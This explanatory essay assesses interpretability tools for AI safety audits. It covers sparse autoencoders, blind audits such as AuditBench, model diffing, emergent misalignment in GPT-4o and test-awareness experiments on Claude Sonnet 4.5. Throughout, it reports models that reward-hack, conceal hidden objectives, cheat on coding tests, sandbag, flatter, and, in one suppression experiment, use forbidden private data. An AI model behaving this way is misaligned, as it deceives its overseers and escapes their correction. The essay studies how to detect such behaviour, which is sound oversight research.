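Finding 100 times as many features would take far more than 100 times the compute. *Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that if an SAE must see each feature a fixed number of times, training text has to grow in proportion to the number of features. Training compute is proportional to the number of dictionary entries multiplied by the amount of text, so a dictionary 100 times larger would need 10,000 times the compute. Gao and colleagues found that for GPT-4 the text needed grew more slowly, roughly as the number of entries to the power of 0.65. At that rate, the larger dictionary would need about 2,000 times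 the compute, but they expect the trend to break at some point, because otherwise each entry would eventually get almost no text to learn from. *Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training the model itself.

Those estimates date from 2024, and some of the inefficiency has since proved avoidable. Gao and colleagues published their method about two weeks after *Scaling Monosemanticity* appeared, and only 7 percent of the entries in their GPT-4 dictionary were dead. That left about 15 million working entries, more than Anthropic's dictionary had, even though Anthropic's was twice as large.

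### When more entries do not mean more features

A dictionary could also gain working entries without gaining many features, because some features may not be single directions with their own entries. They may instead be manifolds, continuous shapes such as a circle. For example, Anthropic suggests that if a model represents midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, this would be some evidence that it represents the week continuously rather than as seven separate features.

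An SAE can cover a circle with a few dictionary entries, each covering one stretch of it, and can reduce its loss a little by using more entries for shorter stretches. Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling until there were dozens of entries. The additional entries made the reconstruction slightly more accurate, but they all described the same feature.

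Whether this crowds out rare features depends on how much each extra entry would reduce the average loss. Suppose a manifold is active on one token in ten, and another entry for it would reduce the loss on those tokens by 0.00001, which lowers the average loss by 0.000001. Suppose also that a rare feature is active on one token in ten million, and its first entry would reduce the loss on those tokens by 1, which lowers the average loss by only 0.0000001. Another entry for the manifold would then reduce the average loss ten times as much, even if the manifold already has thousands of entries.

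Michaud and colleagues simulated a case like this, with one very common manifold and many ordinary features. An SAE with 100 million entries found only 3 million features, because nearly all the other entries went to the manifold.

They don't know whether real SAEs behave this way, because that depends on how quickly feature frequencies fall and on the shapes of real manifolds, and nobody has measured either well enough. However, a feature in a real network can be active at different strengths, so its points may lie at different distances from the centre instead of on a circle. When they trained SAEs on shapes like this, the loss levelled off early as they added entries. If real manifolds are similar, the extra entries could learn rarer features instead. For now, the number of entries in a dictionary is best treated as an upper limit on the number of features it has found.

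### Entries that stay inactive

Even when a concept has an entry, sparsity can keep that entry inactive through feature absorption. Suppose a model represents algebra by adding two directions at right angles, one for mathematics in general and one for what is special about algebra, each at strength 1. An SAE with an entry for each direction rebuilds an algebra token with two active entries, and the sparsity penalty is 2λ. If the algebra entry instead points halfway between the two directions, it can rebuild the token equally well alone, at a strength of about 1.41, and the penalty falls to 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a mathematics entry that stays inactive on algebra. Training similarly favours absorption in an SAE that keeps only the K largest scores, because absorption frees one of the K places for something else.

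Absorption has a known cause, but a reviewer also needs to know about failures with no obvious explanation. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* distinguishes an entry's specificity, which is how likely the concept is to be present when the entry is active, from its sensitivity, which is how likely the entry is to be active when the concept is present. Sensitivity is much like the POD of an inspection. Researchers usually label an entry by reading texts on which it is active, which can only reveal problems with specificity. To find misses, they need examples of the concept chosen independently of the entry.

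Anthropic tried to collect examples of a given concept by having a version of Claude read 160,000 short passages, or about 20 million tokens, and rate how relevant the concept was to each. Too few passages were relevant to the Golden Gate Bridge to measure the sensitivity of its dictionary entry. A dangerous disposition might easily be rarer in ordinary text than such a famous bridge.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, generated examples instead of searching for them. For each entry, they collected 15 passages that activated it and asked a language model to write ten new ones with the same properties. The entry's sensitivity is the fraction of new passages that activate it. For instance, a new sentence about a watermelon-eating contest should activate an entry for watermelons.

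Most entries in a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B did well on this test. But of 1,347 entries that scored highly for interpretability, all of which a reviewer would have found easy to understand, 82 were active on no more than half of the new passages, including 23 that were active on no more than a fifth. When an entry with a sensitivity of 0.2 and no false positives is inactive, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that its concept is present by 0.8, so the inactivity is almost no evidence that the concept is absent.

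To check whether the new passages were simply bad examples, human annotators compared 62 that had failed to activate an entry with texts that had activated it. They rated 79 percent of the failures as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 percent of genuine activating texts. Most of the failures were therefore passages that a person would have expected to activate the entry.

In a set of dictionaries for the same layer, average sensitivity fell from between 0.92 and 0.94 with about 65,000 entries to between 0.85 and 0.87 with about a million. Tian and colleagues found the same trend in seven kinds of SAE, including one designed to cope better with large dictionaries. This makes enumeration harder, because a reviewer needs a large dictionary to include rare concepts, but its entries are more likely to miss them.

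These averages probably don't apply to the rarest entries. Tian and colleagues tested only entries for which they could find 15 examples in two million tokens, and excluded those that often stayed inactive when the text was shortened. These two rules removed 79 percent of the entries in the million-entry dictionaries. A feature active on one token in ten million would have about a one in five chance of appearing in their sample at all, so this method could not show whether its entry was highly sensitive or nearly useless.

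### Entries that may be artefacts

Some entries may not correspond to anything the model has learned. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* compares SAEs for Pythia-70M, a very small language model, with SAEs for an untrained copy. Both sets explained about the same share of the variance in the activations. The untrained copy had learned nothing, so its SAEs could not have found learned concepts. Some of their entries may still follow real patterns in the text, since even an untrained network's activations depend on the words it receives. But a high reconstruction score doesn't show whether a dictionary's entries match concepts the model has learned.

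If a researcher compares 32,000 entries with any property of a text, some will appear related to it by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, borrows a statistical method to separate these from the genuine ones. The method gives each entry a knockoff, an artificial variable with the same pattern of correlations but no information of its own about the property. A classifier then predicts the property from the entries and knockoffs together. An entry passes if the classifier gives it much more weight than it gives the entry's knockoff.

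The knockoffs also let the researcher estimate how many passes are mistakes. An entry with no real connection to the property should score below its knockoff about as often as above it. If a few entries score below their knockoffs by a wide margin, a similar number have probably scored above theirs by a wide margin through luck. The researcher raises the required margin until the estimated share of passes that are mistakes falls below a chosen level.

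Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active entries in a dictionary for Pythia-70M, using about 4,000 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. At the 10 percent level, 129 entries passed, which means that at most 11 could have lost to their knockoffs by the same margin.

The paper describes the other 75 percent as noise or spurious correlations, which goes too far. An entry for names of actors could accurately record something the model represents and still not help decide whether a review is positive. It would fail this test just as a good crack detector would fail a test for corrosion. An entry can also fail because 4,000 sentences are too few to reveal a weak connection. The guarantee for the 129 entries depends on an assumption too, because Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs as if the entries' activity followed a bell curve. SAE entries are usually zero most of the time, so this may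 be a poor approximation.

The method would be more useful to a reviewer who had already found a suspicious entry and wanted to know whether it was connected to, say, deception. She would need texts labelled as deceptive or honest, and enough of them to activate the entry many times. Enkhbayar kept only the most active entries because the method needs more texts than entries, and acknowledges that this may exclude rare but important features.

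## Blind audits and other tests of open search

An incomplete dictionary can still help a researcher find a problem she did not expect, if it happens to cover that problem. To learn how well open search works, some researchers have used SAEs to look for unexpected patterns in data, and others have planted flaws in language models and asked auditors to find them.

### Concepts as inputs and as answers

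Peng and colleagues defend SAEs by distinguishing tasks where a concept is the input, as in "does this text mention dogs?", from tasks where the concept is the answer, as in "what do popular headlines have in common?"

The evidence on supplied concepts is mostly negative. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding an SAE would help a researcher who already had five standard methods, using the 113 classification tasks where SAEs failed to beat ordinary classifiers. For each task, they picked the method that did best on one set of examples, then scored it on another. With plenty of balanced data, they picked the SAE for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding it slightly lowered average performance. SAEs also brought no meaningful average improvement when examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled.

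Wu and colleagues' *AxBench* (2025), the study of 500 concepts, also tested steering, in which researchers make a model write about a chosen subject. Changing the activations with an SAE worked less well than training the model further or simply asking it in a prompt. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got better results from SAEs by choosing the dictionary entries more carefully. They compared each entry's activity with the tags people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and set the steering strength separately for each entry. Their SAEs came close to matching further training, but not prompting. *AxBench* probably underrated SAEs, but the tags are known concepts, so the improvement is weak evidence about whether SAEs can discover unknown ones.

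Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave research on SAEs a lower priority in 2025, after a disappointing result of its own. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests, including some disguised with jailbreaks (text meant to get round a model's safety training). An ordinary probe was almost perfect, even on jailbreaks absent from its training data. A probe that used a single SAE entry could not fit even the training examples. One that used about 20 entries could, but it did worse than the ordinary probe on the new jailbreaks. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse on them, which suggests that the SAE was discarding information about harmful intent.

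The team doubts that SAEs will transform interpretability, but still expects them to help with exploratory debugging, where researchers try to explain a mysterious failure. Peng and colleagues recommend something similar.

### How good the evidence for discovery is

Peng and colleagues' main example of successful discovery is a study by Movva and colleagues, which generated hypotheses from texts paired with numbers, such as news headlines and a measure of how much readers engaged with them. The researchers trained an SAE on vectors representing the texts, selected the entries that predicted the number, and had a language model describe those entries. Each description became a hypothesis about what makes a headline popular. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using older methods such as topic modelling, and raters found its hypotheses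 more helpful. Movva also co-wrote Peng's paper, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

Other attempts at discovery have had less clear results. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs to look for badly labelled data and for spurious correlations, accidental patterns that a classifier can exploit. Both are discovery tasks because nobody specifies the pattern beforehand. The SAEs looked promising until the researchers tried simpler methods, which did about as well. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising results repeatedly disappeared once the researchers had worked hard on a strong alternative.

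The DeepMind team had a similar experience when its SAE probes revealed that the harmful and harmless requests in its data differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team found this useful, but thinks it could plausibly have noticed the problem without SAEs, given more time. The distinction between known and unknown concepts therefore explains only some of the disagreement about SAEs.

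Missed features also matter less in discovery tasks than in safety inspections. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) report that SAEs recovered only 9 percent of the true features in a synthetic test where those features were known. A social scientist could be very happy with such a tool if the 9 percent included one good hypothesis, but a safety reviewer who found nothing wrong in the 9 percent would have learned almost nothing about the rest.

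### Unknown to whom

Peng and colleagues explain in a footnote that an "unknown" concept is one the researcher can't specify beforehand as the answer to her question. The concept itself may be familiar. For example, a researcher knows what surprise is but may not know that it predicts how many people click on a headline.

This is a modest sense of "unknown", but it covers some serious engineering failures, including the stress corrosion at Civaux and the cold dwell fatigue in the Air France hub. A method that could suggest familiar problems in unexpected places would be useful even if it never found anything new to science.

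This method would probably struggle with a problem that has no name. Peng and colleagues treat a concept as something people can describe in ordinary language, and a language model supplies the description. Suppose an entry tracks some unfamiliar state of the model that makes it behave dangerously. If half of the texts on which the entry is active are formal emails, the labelling model may label it "formal emails". That label does badly when researchers test it on new texts, but so do the labels of useless entries, so the researchers have no particular reason to investigate this one.

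People can describe new things by combining old words, so this is a difficulty rather than a strict limit. But someone has to look closely enough to notice that the old description is wrong.

### A hidden objective and four teams

Blind audits test open search of a language model more directly. Organisers plant a flaw in a model and see whether auditors can find it without being told what it is. Marks and colleagues ran an audit like this in 2025 for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

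Marks and colleagues trained a language model to have a hidden objective of reward hacking. Developers often train a reward model to imitate human ratings, then train a language model to give answers that the reward model rates highly. If the reward model makes systematic mistakes, the language model can learn to exploit them with answers that score well but that people don't want. Marks and colleagues used documents describing this behaviour to help instil it, and trained the model to conceal its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated found the objective.

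The auditors had a harder job than the inspectors in ENIQ's blind trials, who know what kind of flaw their procedure is designed to find, so finding the objective was an achievement. But all four teams were tested on the same flaw in the same model, so we learn little about how well auditors would find other flaws.

People also can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that can audit a model afresh as often as researchers like. One agent could chat with the model, search its training data by meaning and use interpretability tools. In one run, it guessed from the interpretability tools' output that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing.

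The agent uncovered the hidden objective in 13 percent of attempts. It tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 percent. For comparison, four independent attempts would include at least one success about 43 percent of the time, but an auditor would still have to recognise which answer was right. Anthropic had used this audit while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

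Anthropic calls both the interpretability tools and the training data search key to success, but this doesn't show how much interpretability adds for an auditor who can already search the data. The search may have been unusually powerful here because the organisers had trained the model on documents describing the flaw, and such documents would rarely exist for a flaw that arose by accident.

Another of Anthropic's agents held hundreds of conversations with test models and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. It also produced many transcripts that a person had to review. Researchers chose the ten behaviours, so the result can't be used to estimate the detection rate for flaws in general. Even if the behaviours had been a random sample from a larger population, the 95 percent confidence interval for the detection rate would run from about 35 to 93 percent. Anthropic has used auditing agents to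 look for scheming, self-preservation and other behaviours in Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with 56 models, all based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or making up citations about AI safety.

The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, by training a model either on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour or on 40,000 documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. The first used answers with any confessions removed. The second, called KTO, also penalised the original confessions. These combinations produced 56 models.

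The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also gets one extra tool. After a limited investigation it submits up to ten guesses, and it succeeds if any of them describes the planted behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every model and tool.

Several tools change how the agent gets text out of the model. With prefilling, the agent writes the beginning of the model's answer. With user sampling, the model writes what a user might say. With text completion, the model continues raw text outside any conversation. In the "scaffolded" versions, another language model writes up to 100 varied inputs at a time instead of the agent. Petri is a separate auditing agent whose earlier conversations the main agent can read. Honesty steering changes the model's activations in a direction that distinguishes honest from dishonest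 answers.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate across all models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 percent |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0 percent |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2 percent |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6 percent |
| The same three without scaffolding | 34.5 to 35.0 percent |
| Petri | 30.9 percent |
| Honesty steering | 22.3 percent |

The best tools did not read the model's activations. Interpretability tools helped with some models, but SAEs helped little on average with any type of model. Honesty steering did harm partly because it made models report problems they didn't have, which the agent then wasted time investigating.

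The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on models trained on documents without KTO and 22.2 percent of the time on models trained on conversations with KTO. On the latter, no tool raised the success rate more than 2.1 percentage points above that of ordinary chat, and most lowered it.

Success also depended on the behaviour. The last two rows of this table cover only models trained without KTO, and the AI regulation row covers only those trained on documents.

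| Planted behaviour | Ordinary chat | With another tool |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds information that might be used to harm animals | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64 with Petri |
| Agrees with users even when they are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 with Petri |
| Expresses scepticism about specific AI regulations | 1 of 16 | 8 of 16 with SAEs, 15 of 16 with scaffolded text completion |
| Gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback | Rarely | 15 of 16 (documents) and 14 of 16 (conversations) with scaffolded user sampling |

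The result for AI regulation is the clearest success for SAEs. They revealed entries for AI governance and criticism of governments, which prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. However, the researchers had tuned the SAE tool on this model and 11 others, so it might do worse on a model outside that set. Three other tools also did better than it on this model.

Sometimes a tool revealed the right evidence, but the agent failed to use it. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given test cases. The SAE showed entries for competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Inspectors at Chooz may have made a similar mistake. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may make this mistake less often.

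### What the auditors already know

The agent in *AuditBench* is not told which behaviour the organisers planted, but its instructions reveal quite a lot about it. They repeat throughout the investigation that there is a specific, concerning behaviour to find, and they rule out refusals, ordinary jailbreaks, garbled text and formatting problems. The language model that writes the scaffolded inputs receives a further hint that the behaviour isn't toxic but is related to general worries about AI safety.

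The SAE tool narrows the search too. Before the agent sees the entries, a language model filters them, keeping those about goals, strategic behaviour and other specific subjects. It removes entries about punctuation or generic assistant behaviour, and those without a meaningful description. This is sensible when thousands of entries would overwhelm the agent, but it means the researchers assumed in advance that the flaw would not appear in the kinds of entries they removed.

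An agent that knows there is a flaw has no reason to report a clean result. It can submit ten guesses and is not penalized if nine are wrong. The benchmark therefore gives a detection rate but no false-call rate. Researchers would need both to work out how much a clean result should reassure a developer, and they can only measure the false-call rate by auditing models without planted flaws.

Anthropic has done this on a small scale. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two benign ones. With so few models, these results show only that, at 95 percent confidence, the detection rate is above about 37 percent and the false-call rate is below about 78 percent. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to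 hide what they were doing, and they limit their conclusion to overt sabotage by current Claude models.

The scoring in *AuditBench* is a more basic restriction, because an agent gets no credit for finding a problem that was not planted, even a serious one. Another language model receives a description of the planted behaviour and checks whether any of the agent's guesses matches it. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the flaws that the original Llama model already had, and they acknowledge that this complicates the scoring.

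The audit's designers could have counted any genuine problem as a success, but then they could not have calculated a detection rate, because they would not have known how many problems there were to find. A blind audit can therefore measure a detection rate only for problems that its designers know about and the auditors don't. Capture-recapture methods try to estimate the total number of problems statistically, including those nobody has found, but they rely on assumptions of their own.

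### Whether success on many flaws shows breadth

A defender of blind audits can reply that no test includes every case it is meant to assess. An arithmetic exam, for example, doesn't include every possible sum. If auditors can find flattery, invented citations and political bias without knowing which to look for, they are probably using a general ability that should also help them find a flaw nobody listed.

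This is a good reason to consider blind audits more relevant to open search than a test with one known flaw, but its strength depends on how many different flaws the organisers use. Running the agent 16 times on each of 56 models produces 896 results for each tool, but those results cover only 14 behaviours. Even if the agent reliably found all 14, we could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that it would find at least about 81 percent of behaviours chosen in the same way. To claim 90 percent, the organisers would need 29 behaviours and no misses, by the same arithmetic as NASA's 29 cracks.

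"Chosen in the same way" is also a large assumption. People can only plant flaws that they can think of and know how to train into a model, so a set of planted flaws may leave out the ones that are hardest to imagine, which an open search is supposed to catch.

The results also suggest that some of the breadth comes from how the researchers made the models. When the agent used scaffolded user sampling on the model that praises Anthropic researchers, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. These messages revealed something about its training data, from which the agent could infer the flaw. Scaffolded text completion succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on models trained on documents, but its advantage largely disappeared on models trained with KTO on conversations. These tools may be good at finding traces of a particular kind of training, whatever behaviour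 that training produced.

A flaw that develops during ordinary training might leave fainter traces. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit because narrow training changes only a small and interpretable part of a model's representations. They also describe an audit by Taylor and colleagues of models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. Auditors who could only interact with those models from outside failed to identify them.

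Organisers could test breadth more directly by keeping the people who choose the flaws separate from the people who build the tools. *AuditBench* offers a partial version of this test, because its researchers tuned their tools on six of the 14 behaviours and kept the other eight for the final test. Scaffolded user sampling then found one of those eight, the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers. That result is better evidence of breadth than the SAE's success on AI regulation. If a tool did equally well on both groups, there would be reason to expect it to work on a fifteenth behaviour, but less reason to expect it to work on a flaw that didn't come from a list of behaviours.

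### A flaw the organisers had not planted

*AuditBench* turned out to contain a flaw like that. The original versions of some models would finish their answer and then write the user's next message as well. Sheshadri and colleagues discovered this when they had a language model read 11,060 audit transcripts and look for any behaviour other than the planted one. It appeared in about a fifth of the transcripts, almost all from models trained with KTO. The cause was a mistake in the training data. On average, 11 percent of the KTO examples had a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated their experiments.

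This was a successful open search, because nobody had told the scanning model what to look for. The main agent would have received no credit for the same discovery. It had instructions to ignore formatting problems, and the SAE filter discards entries about whose turn it is to speak, so it would probably have removed the most useful ones.

The flaw was also very common, appearing in two thirds of the worst model's responses to a set of test prompts. The scan flagged other odd behaviours, but these came up in fewer than 1 percent of repeated attempts, and the researchers suspect they were random accidents. They may well be right, although a dangerous disposition that appears only in rare circumstances could look the same. For the invented user messages, the researchers could also check models that had not been through the faulty training, and neither the original Llama model nor the models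 trained without KTO had the problem.

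## Comparing a model with a reference

Sheshadri and colleagues used unaffected models as a reference to check a flaw they had already found. A reference can also help people find flaws they don't yet know about. They record how something behaves while they believe it is sound, then look for departures from that behavior, without specifying beforehand what kind of flaw would cause them.

### Novelty detection in structures

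Engineers who practise structural health monitoring judge a bridge or an aircraft from sensors that stay on it. Many of their systems record vibration, since damage makes a structure less stiff and so changes how it vibrates. Worden, Farrar, Manson and Park proposed a set of axioms for the field in 2007, which UC San Diego lists on its page about the subject. Three of them bear on open search:

- To assess damage, engineers have to compare two states of the system.
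- They can detect and locate damage without labelled examples, but they generally need labelled examples to identify its type and severity.
- Unless they choose carefully what to extract from the measurements, more sensitivity to damage brings more sensitivity to changes in weather and use.

Suppose a footbridge vibrates 2.00 times a second on average, and its readings during one spring have a standard deviation of 0.01. Engineers can score each new reading by dividing its distance from 2.00 by 0.01, and raise an alarm when the score exceeds 3. If a crack lowers the frequency to 1.96, the reading scores 4. *Using Novelty Detection To Diagnose Damage In Structures With Time-varying Parameters* (Surace and Worden, 1998) describes novelty detection this way, with a single index and an alarm threshold.

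The engineers could detect the crack without knowing it was a crack. But a loose bearing could also lower the frequency to 1.96, and they would need readings from bridges with each fault to tell the two apart. *Topics in Modal Analysis & Testing* describes work on the wing of a Gnat trainer aircraft, where engineers wanted to know which part of the wing was damaged. They collected data for every damage case and trained a classifier on novelty scores. They therefore needed labelled examples even to locate the damage, which is possible without labels according to the axiom.

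A sensitive comparison can also flag harmless changes. In the footbridge example, a heatwave might lower the frequency to 1.96, just as the crack does. If the engineers add readings from a whole year, the average might stay at 2.00 while the standard deviation rises to 0.03. A reading of 1.96 then scores only 1.3, so neither the heatwave nor the crack raises an alarm.

A better solution is to predict the frequency from the temperature and score the difference between the measured and predicted frequencies. *Damage Diagnosis Considering Changing Environmental Conditions*, a report from Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes a system that learns the natural variation with a neural network trained to reconstruct its own input, somewhat like an SAE. This helps only with variation that the engineers have recorded. In *Long-term stability of normal condition data for novelty detection*, Manson,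 Pierce and colleagues (2000) studied how a composite plate's normal readings varied with room temperature and as the instruments were run in.

In *Discussion about the Axioms of Structural Health Monitoring*, Dixit disputes that engineers need two states. A shopper can reject a bad tomato without having seen it when it was good, he argues, and railway workers judge a rail by the sound it makes when they tap it. One published method locates damage in a beam from its curvature alone. Worden and colleagues answer that this method has an implicit baseline, the standard theory of how an undamaged beam bends. Dixit replies that such knowledge is not a second state.

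For bridges this is partly a dispute about words, but for language models it makes a practical difference. Anyone can see that a model is behaving badly if it tells a user to rob a bank, just as the shopper can with the tomato. But nobody has a theory of what a sound model's activations look like, so researchers who want to search the internals have to record a reference.

### The same steps in a network

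Researchers call this model diffing. They usually compare two checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose an earlier and a later checkpoint.
2. Run both on the same inputs and record how active each dictionary entry is, on average, in each.
3. Rank the entries by how much their activity changed.
4. Read texts that activate the top entries and work out what the entries represent.
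5. Add an entry's direction to the earlier model's activations, or subtract it from the later model's, and see whether the behaviour changes.

The inputs matter as much as the checkpoints. Another of the axioms is that the size of the smallest damage engineers can detect is inversely proportional to the range of frequencies at which they shake the structure. Likewise, if two checkpoints differ only when users ask about explosives, researchers who compare them on small talk will find no difference.

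An ordinary SAE is also a weak tool when the two models differ a great deal, because a dictionary learned from one model may lack entries for features that exist only in the other. A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained on both. For each input it produces one list of active entries, z, and uses a separate decoder to rebuild each model's activations:

x̂_base = D_base z and x̂_tuned = D_tuned z

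Each entry therefore has two directions, one per model, and their lengths show how much each model uses it. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) summarises this in a ratio:

R = ‖d_base‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_tuned‖)

An entry with R near 0.5 is common to both models. If R is near 1, only the base model uses it, and if R is near 0, it seems to be new in the later model. A reviewer could read the new entries first.

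Some entries that seem new in the later model represent features the base model also has. Suppose a feature has strength 0.20 in the later model and 0.09 in the base model, and the crosscoder has the sparsity penalty from the earlier example, with λ at 0.2. Representing the feature in the base model would reduce the squared error by 0.0081 but increase the penalty by 0.018, so training sets the base model's direction to zero. R is then 0, although the base model has the feature at nearly half the strength. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) reports that problems of this kind affected most of the entries that seemed to exist only in a chat model. Crosscoders that keep a fixed number of the largest scores do not have the penalty that causes this error.

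Crosscoders can also miss features that only one model has. Training tends to favour shared features, because an entry for a shared feature reduces the error in both models, while an entry for a new feature reduces it in only one. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes one remedy, which reserves 10 percent of the dictionary for shared features and lets those entries be active more often. This leaves more room for differences in the other 90 percent.

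### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

Fine-tuning is further training of a model on a small set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, a side effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme, although nobody had planted that behaviour.

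The OpenAI researchers wanted to know what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o. They ran the model on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misbehaviour, before and after fine-tuning, and compared the activity of 2.1 million dictionary entries from the middle layer. They kept the 1,000 entries whose activity rose most and added each one's direction to the original model's activations. Ten entries stood out because adding them strongly increased misaligned answers in the original model and subtracting them reduced such answers in the fine-tuned models.

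The most powerful of the ten features, which Wang and colleagues call the toxic persona feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. The change in its activity separated every misaligned model from every aligned one across the code and advice datasets. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm or to satirical bad advice. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with their other habits.

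This is one of the better results for open search, because the ranking produced an explanation that nobody had put into it. But the search was for the cause of a known problem. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they already had the behaviour, prompts that triggered it and a model that could grade it, and that the fine-tuning was brief and narrow enough to make the cause easy to spot. They also had a clue from o3-mini's written reasoning, which sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona when they produced the same effect in that model.

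Some of their other experiments come closer to a search for an unknown problem. In one, they dropped the 44 prompts and ranked entries by their change on the fine-tuning data alone. The toxic persona and three sarcasm entries were still in the top 100, so a reviewer who read all 100 labels might have become suspicious. The researchers don't know how well they could then identify which entries cause harm without the prompts.

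In another experiment, they mixed good and bad examples. The toxic persona feature became substantially more active when 5 percent of the examples were bad, although the model still scored zero for misalignment. The score rose above zero when 25 percent of the health advice examples or 75 percent of the code examples were bad. The feature was also more active in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests. That model also scored zero on the main evaluation, but further tests showed that it had become more deceptive.

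The feature can therefore give warning before an ordinary evaluation does, at least for problems related to the one that led researchers to it. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on human-written answers and code, including harmless examples, made the model slightly incoherent and occasionally malicious, but the toxic persona feature hardly responded, so monitoring that feature alone would have missed the problem. Wang and colleagues think this is a different effect.

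OpenAI's researchers concluded that SAEs were more useful than they had thought and could form part of an early warning system. Outsiders can't check the feature because OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-4o's weights, but other groups have found something similar in open models. Soligo and colleagues subtracted the average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned answers, which gave them one direction. Removing it made many different misaligned models behave better. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts a small set of persona directions before any fine-tuning and shows that they matter for the misalignment that follows.

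These results make the persona explanation more credible. They support SAEs less strongly, because Soligo and colleagues needed only a subtraction. However, they needed misaligned answers before they could do the subtraction.

### Feature comparisons in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a safety report released with the model, compares features across post-training, the stage that turns a network trained on text into an assistant. Researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of one checkpoint and checked that it rebuilt the activations of other checkpoints about equally well. They then compared an early checkpoint with the final model on several sets of inputs, including honeypots, which are invented scenarios that tempt the model to do something wrong.

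On one set of 100 honeypots, the entry for fake or suspicious content rose most. Entries for machine-generated text, fictional content and discussions of AI safety also reached the top ten on at least one honeypot set. The researchers took this as evidence that the model had become better at recognising tests. On the set of 100, they recorded activations only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not explain the rise there.

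The model made such remarks in more than 80 percent of those scenarios, so the comparison did not reveal an unsuspected problem. But it did identify entries the researchers could intervene on. They suppressed these entries, and other directions that seemed related to tests, one at a time.

| Test set | Model mentions a test, normally | Misaligned actions, normally | Misaligned actions with a direction suppressed |
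|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots | Over 80 percent | 0 | 0 to 9 percent |
| Research sabotage | 100 percent | 0 | At most a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10 percent | 0 | 0 |

On the synthetic honeypots, suppressing ten random entries to the same degree produced no misaligned actions, so the increase didn't come just from disturbing the network. In one example from separate automated audits, the model normally refused to train on private user data marked "do not use". With the entry for fake content suppressed, it used the data and wrote that it was breaking the policy.

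Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaves well partly because it recognises tests, but that it had also improved in other ways. Even with the most effective suppression, it misbehaved less often on the synthetic honeypots than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved about 11 percent of the time. In 1,000 runs of an earlier checkpoint, the entries were only a little better than chance at predicting whether the model would behave well or badly in a run where it had not mentioned a test.

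No entries for deception or secrecy were among the largest changes. Anthropic describes these experiments as "far from airtight" and says they don't rule out strategic deception. That seems right, since the researchers used one layer, one dictionary and a short list of entries for each set of inputs.

They also tried a method that needs no dictionary. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the researchers exaggerated the difference between two models' scores:

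amplified = later + α × (later − earlier)

If the odds of one token against another are 1 to 1,000 in the earlier model and 1 to 100 in the later one, then with α at 1 they are 1 to 10 in the amplified model. Finding a behaviour that is becoming more common but is still rare would therefore take far fewer samples. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, amplification made the model mention tests more often and earlier. It also made the model blunter, which Anthropic attributes to training against flattery.

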